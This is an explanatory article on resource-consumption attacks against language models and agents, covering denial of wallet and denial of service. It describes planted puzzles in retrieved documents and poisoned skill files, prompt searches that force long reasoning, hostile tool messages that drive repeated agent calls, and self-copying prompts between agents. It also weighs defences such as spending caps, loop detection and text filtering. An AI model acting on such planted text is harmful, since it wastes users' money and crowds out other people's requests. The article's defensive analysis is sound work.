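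A denial of wallet leaves the service running. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett formally defined it in 2021 for cloud services that charge by use. In a denial of service, long generations occupy the processors and memory that other people's requests need, so the service slows down or stops. Such disruption can happen without an attacker. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose launch attracted so many users that the service was disrupted.

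A spending limit can turn a denial of wallet into a denial of service. If the invoice assistant may spend $5 a day and a hostile email uses that up by 9 a.m., the firm loses only $5, but the assistant can't process invoices until the next day.

### From sponge examples to reasoning models

The idea is older than chatbots. In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues crafted inputs that made neural networks use as much energy or time as possible. The attack works because two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains. For example, some processors save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and the crafted inputs can leave fewer zeros to skip. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that energy use and delay increased about 30 times for language models whose internals the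 attackers could inspect. A single input also increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

Later attacks made models produce more output. A language model normally finishes its reply by generating a special end token, and an attacker can look for text that makes this token less likely. One example is the string Geiping and colleagues used to stretch Llama-2's replies to 6,019 tokens.

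Reasoning models made the attack easier because they generate more tokens when a problem seems to require them, so the attacker only has to supply such a problem. In *Inducing Overthink* (2026), a program altered the logic of mathematics problems and lengthened the output by up to 26.1 times. Problems developed on a small model also lengthened the output of large commercial models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues divide the resulting behaviour into two types. In *overthinking*, the model stays on the task and eventually stops normally, but produces far more text than the task needs. In *unbounded drift*, the task and the normal stopping process no longer control the output, and the model may repeat itself until something cuts it off. Each repeated passage makes another repetition more likely.

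The distinction matters for defence because software can recognise a repeated phrase much more easily than an unnecessary but sensible calculation. The boundary is loose, though. For example, the survey counts planted puzzles as overthinking, even though a model that solves one is no longer working only on the user's request.

### Puzzles planted in documents

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted puzzles in documents that a model would read to answer someone else's question. They wanted the answer to stay correct, because a strange answer might lead the user to investigate. Many providers hide the model's reasoning, so a user may have no other sign of the attack.

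A problem that is easier for people can make a model reason for longer than a harder one. Across three models, a Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when a puzzle has many small steps they can check, because they keep finding errors and going back. For the main tests, the researchers used calculations about sequences of decisions and rewards, and searched for versions that produced especially long reasoning.

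The largest reported increases among nine models were 13 times on FreshQA, a set of factual questions with Wikipedia pages, 46 times on SQuAD, which uses short Wikipedia passages, and 12 times on MuSR, a set of stories that require several steps of inference. The results for OpenAI's o1 show why the multiples differ so much.

| Questions | Reasoning tokens normally | With a planted puzzle | Increase |
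|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times |
| MuSR, locating objects | 720 | 7,320 | 10 times |
| MuSR, assigning people to tasks | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 times |

The puzzle added between 6,360 and 7,280 tokens in every row. The increase was 46-fold for SQuAD mainly because its questions needed so little reasoning without the puzzle. At $10 per million tokens, the attack would add 6 to 7 cents to the cost of answering any of these questions, so the number of added tokens is a better guide to the financial loss than the multiple.

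The answers usually stayed plausible and almost never mentioned the puzzle, but their accuracy sometimes fell. Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries dropped from 80% to 66%. On FreshQA, o1's accuracy rose from 91% to 95%, which could easily be chance.

Kumar and colleagues also planted puzzles in the files coding agents read. The abstract reports that reasoning increased by up to 17 times, but the detailed results and the conclusion give a maximum of 12.7 times. That maximum came from OpenCode, an open-source agent running the model Kimi K2.6, after it read a poisoned skill file (a set of instructions for a type of task). With the same kind of file, reasoning increased 4.3 times in Codex and 2.8 times in Claude Code. All the programs the agents wrote still passed their tests.

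Counting only reasoning tokens misses many of the extra tokens that coding agents use. Codex's reasoning rose by about 600 tokens, but its output rose by more than 7,000 because coding agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the puzzle.

### Crowding out other users

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who use a service directly. Their program searches for prompts of about 20 tokens that produce very long replies, using only the length of each reply as feedback. They estimate that finding an effective prompt costs less than 50 cents on the models they priced. The prompts often don't work on unrelated models, so an attacker may need to repeat the search for each target.

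The researchers then attacked a server of their own. At 5 to 10 prompts a minute, a rate that many services allow a single user, throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal and delays grew by up to 100 times. A standard formula from queueing theory explains how so few prompts can do this:

average number of replies in progress = arrivals per minute × minutes per reply.

Li and colleagues estimate that each prompt caused about four minutes of computation. At ten prompts a minute, about 40 replies would be in progress at once, even if the server did not slow down under the load. Each unfinished reply also occupies memory. After 80 prompts, the busiest processor was using 8 gigabytes instead of 4, and requests began to fail.

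This result is little evidence of how large commercial services would cope. The server in the detailed test had four consumer graphics cards and ran a small model with 8 billion parameters, although the paper's introduction describes a machine with 16 specialised processors. The server also slowed significantly when the researchers limited every reply to 256 tokens. Ten such replies a minute is only about 43 tokens a second, which ten honest users could easily request. The test therefore shows that a small server is easy to overload, but it would take far more hostile traffic to slow a provider with thousands of processors by the same amount.

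Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write short puzzles that cause long reasoning. Prompts averaging 60 tokens made ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, generate an average of 17,096 tokens, about 287 times the length of the prompt. That is only 43% more than the average of 11,926 tokens the same models generated for legitimate problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition.

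Liu and colleagues also simulated a server that handles one request at a time. They replaced 10% of the honest requests with attack prompts and varied the maximum length of a reply.

| Maximum reply | Honest requests per minute, no attack | With 10% hostile requests | Computing time spent on hostile requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27.4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43.0% |
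| 16,000 tokens | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64.3% |

With the longest replies, the attack halved the number of honest requests the server could handle. The exact figures are uncertain, because if hostile requests take 64.3% of the time on a server that handles one request at a time, honest throughput should fall by about 64%, not 50%. Random variation may explain the gap, as the simulation used only 100 honest questions and ten attack prompts.

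The honest requests were also short factual questions, so the contrast with the attack is likely near its largest. On a service whose users mostly ask for mathematical proofs, a hostile request would take a much smaller share of the computing time. The simulation also doesn't account for commercial servers processing many requests together.

### Agents multiply the cost

A limit on the length of each output does not limit the total cost of an agent, because an agent calls the model many times for one request. With a limit of *M* tokens per output, an agent that calls the model *n* times can generate up to *n* × *M* tokens.

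In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with tools under an attacker's control. The tool's messages made the agent call the tool repeatedly, with long and useless details in each call, before the tool returned the correct result. On one set of tasks, Mistral Large generated an average of 57,255 tokens per request instead of 87, or 658 times as many. At $10 per million tokens, the output would cost 57 cents instead of less than a tenth of a cent. On another set, Llama 3.3 70B generated 81,830 tokens instead of 260 and still completed 96.2% of the tasks, compared with 98.1% normally.

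Each output in these tests was limited to 16,384 tokens, so the totals were several times the most a single answer could have used. The researchers tested a simulated agent rather than a commercial one, on simple tasks that normally need a single tool. The multiples would be smaller for tasks that are already long.

Repeated calls also increase the cost of input, because the provider normally bills the earlier messages and tool results again with each new call. If the first call has *P* input tokens and every tool result adds *T* more, *N* calls use a total of

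*N* × *P* + [*N* × (*N* − 1) ÷ 2] × *T* input tokens.

Suppose *P* is 2,000 and *T* is 1,000. Five calls use 20,000 input tokens, which cost 4 cents at $2 per million. Fifty calls use 1,325,000 input tokens, which cost $2.65, or about 66 times as much for ten times as many calls. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but the number of tokens grows the same way.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in more than 240 sessions with six families of models. A tool the agent was already allowed to use returned padded results and encouraged further calls. Of the 69 attack sessions the researchers could price, 51 cost more than 10 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. Nine ordinary sessions, on a different task, cost at most 2.5 cents each.

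The paper's most striking figure, an amplification of 14,293 times, compares a session's total input with the input of its first call, so a long session without an attack would also score high. When the researchers compared attacks with ordinary work over the same four turns, the attacks cost at most 31% more. Most of the damage therefore came from keeping the agent running, which failed with some models. Llama 3.3 70B stopped within two turns in all nine sessions with the simplest attack.

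The increase was smaller in a setting closer to real use. *Clawdrain* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a malicious skill installed in the agent OpenClaw increased its token use by 6 to 7 times, or about 9 times when the agent kept failing and retrying.

Some agents also start sub-agents to divide a task. If an agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and each of those does the same, 40 agents are running. Even if each is limited to 4,000 output tokens, together they can generate 160,000 tokens, which cost $1.60. An attack can also spread between existing agents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe CORBA, in which a prompt copies itself from agent to agent and keeps them exchanging useless messages. To contain such costs, the software has to count every agent's tokens against the request that started them all.

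Wasteful computation can continue after the agent has replied. The same survey notes that agents with computer access may start background programs with no clear stopping condition, so an operator has to end those programs as well as the conversation.

### Limits on tokens, money and time

At $10 per million output tokens, capping an answer at 4,000 tokens limits its output cost to 4 cents. But the AIME problems took about three times as many tokens on average, so a cap this low would cut off many legitimate solutions. Kumar and colleagues note that users may then pay for an incomplete or empty reply. A low cap is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but not for one that helps with mathematics.

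A token budget for each user allows an occasional question that uses many tokens, as long as the user's total stays within the limit. It works poorly against someone with many accounts. It also doesn't protect the victim of an indirect attack, because the wasted tokens count against the victim's budget.

Budgets can stop honest work when it is nearly finished. Zhang, Xia and colleagues gave an agent 24 honest tasks with a limit of 10 cents each. It completed 13, and the limit interrupted nine others after they had passed nine of ten milestones. The user would have paid for most of the work on those nine and received no finished result. The agent completed 22 tasks when the software instead released up to 16 cents per task as it confirmed progress. The researchers acknowledge that the larger budget alone could explain the improvement.

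Limits on tool calls cause similar problems. A rule that allowed at most five consecutive turns with tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs of 8 to 12 steps. A revised rule that also considered how fast the input was growing interrupted none, although a separate spending limit still stopped seven.

The full set of controls stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. Recorded attacks cannot adapt to a new limit, so the researchers also designed seven attacks to test the controls separately. With all the controls on, including a spending limit of 10 cents, none of the seven cost more than 10.5 cents before the software stopped it. The total could slightly exceed the limit because the software checked it only between calls. These results are good evidence that a cap outside the model can limit the loss.

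A time limit also protects against delays that use few tokens, such as the web page Google found that never finishes loading. But the limit becomes stricter when the server is busy. If a model generates 50 tokens a second, a one-minute limit allows 3,000 tokens. If an attack halves the speed, honest users get only 1,500 and may lose answers that would normally finish in time. A limit on processor time per request avoids this problem, because time spent waiting for other requests does not count.

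### Recognising wasted computation

Loop detection stops a reply when the same phrases recur too often. It can catch unbounded drift but misses varied text that serves no purpose. When Li and colleagues tested a detector that counted repeated four-token sequences, the server failed after only a few dozen attack prompts. The detector also slowed the service from the start, because it had to inspect every reply. It could cut off legitimate replies too, since a long table or a systematic check of many cases may repeat the same phrases.

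Liu and colleagues tried a more sophisticated check, in which GPT-4o looked for signs of excessive reasoning in the first 2,000 tokens of each reply. It flagged 1.3% of the replies to their attack prompts and 1.1% of the replies to ordinary AIME problems, so it barely distinguished the attack from difficult mathematics.

For indirect attacks, the software can filter retrieved text before the main model reads it. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o remove material that was irrelevant to the user's question. This stopped the extra reasoning when the researchers had worked the puzzle into the story. But accuracy fell from 60% without an attack to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures), probably because the filter also removed clues. When the puzzle was unrelated to the story, the extra reasoning remained and accuracy fell to zero.

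Rewriting the text in different words worked better against unrelated puzzles, where reasoning fell to about half its normal amount and accuracy was 50%. Against puzzles that were part of the story, reasoning was still 1.5 times normal and accuracy was 40%. Cleaning also adds a model call to every request, so an operator pays for it even when there is no attack. It is riskiest for honest questions that depend on a small detail in a long document.

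Some providers let developers set a model's reasoning effort. On o1, the planted puzzle produced 4,940 reasoning tokens at low effort, 7,310 at medium and 10,180 at high. Low effort produced about half as many tokens as high effort, but still about 14 times the model's normal amount.

Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the reasoning effort according to the user's question alone, so that planted text cannot raise it. This would work well for "when does the museum open?" but less well for "do these two contracts conflict?" The second question is short but may need a great deal of reasoning, because the difficulty lies in the contracts, which the software would ignore when setting the effort.

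### Sharing a server and trimming an agent's history

A provider can also keep long replies from blocking other users. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that gave each request 1,024 tokens, then moved it behind the waiting requests. This kept the server running during an attack from one user. But honest users with long questions were repeatedly interrupted, and several simultaneous attackers could still fill the queue. For a hard question, though, a late answer is usually better than one cut short by a cap.

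An agent's software can reduce how much old text it sends to the model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues found that keeping every tool result in full made sessions 21% to 36% more expensive than deleting or summarising old results. But when the software deleted old results, agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that needed the earlier information, with each of two model providers. When it kept short summaries of the facts instead, agents completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other.

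The same group checked how often developers build limits into tool servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services. Of 95 randomly chosen public projects, 17 had at least one of the safeguards they looked for, and only one limited cost. Systems that use the other 94 may still be protected, because the application that runs the agent can set its own limits. The application is also the better place for limits, since only it can add up the cost of all its tools and model calls.

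For most agents, the best arrangement is probably a spending limit for the whole request, including sub-agents, with the user able to approve more. An attack could then waste only a known amount. The software should save the work when it reaches the limit, so that a legitimate task can continue from where it stopped. The limit has to be high enough that users rarely need to approve more, to avoid approval fatigue.

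### Do falling token prices reduce the risk?

Lower prices reduce the loss from each attack. If both prices in the first example fell by 90%, the inflated request would cost 1.9 cents instead of 18.9 cents. It would still cost 21 times as much as the ordinary request, but few operators would notice unless the attack were repeated thousands of times.

The saving disappears if agents use enough extra tokens. In the example with 50 calls, the input cost $2.65. At a tenth of the price, $2.65 would cover one session of about 161 calls, only a little over three times as many, because the input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Zhang, Xia and colleagues cite data from the model service OpenRouter showing that the average combined length of a request and its reply rose from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025.

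Kumar and colleagues argue that the risk is rising because newer models cost more and reason for longer under attack. In their tests, Claude Fable 5 generated about 3,900 reasoning tokens in response to a planted puzzle, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report that the price per million tokens rose from $3 to $50, but this seems to compare an input price with an output price, since Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At output prices, the reasoning in each attacked request would have cost about 2.6 cents on the older model and 19.5 cents on the newer one.

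That is still a large increase, but Fable 5 belongs to a more expensive class of model, so the comparison does not show that prices are rising in general. Operators can benefit from falling prices by switching to a cheaper model for simple tasks, but if they always use the most capable model, an attack may cost them more every year.

Denial of service depends on computing capacity more than on price. An attacker needs more hostile requests to fill a server if prices fall because each processor generates more tokens per second, but not if they fall because providers accept lower profits. A provider that charges a flat fee still pays the same for the tokens an attacker wastes when its competitors cut their prices.
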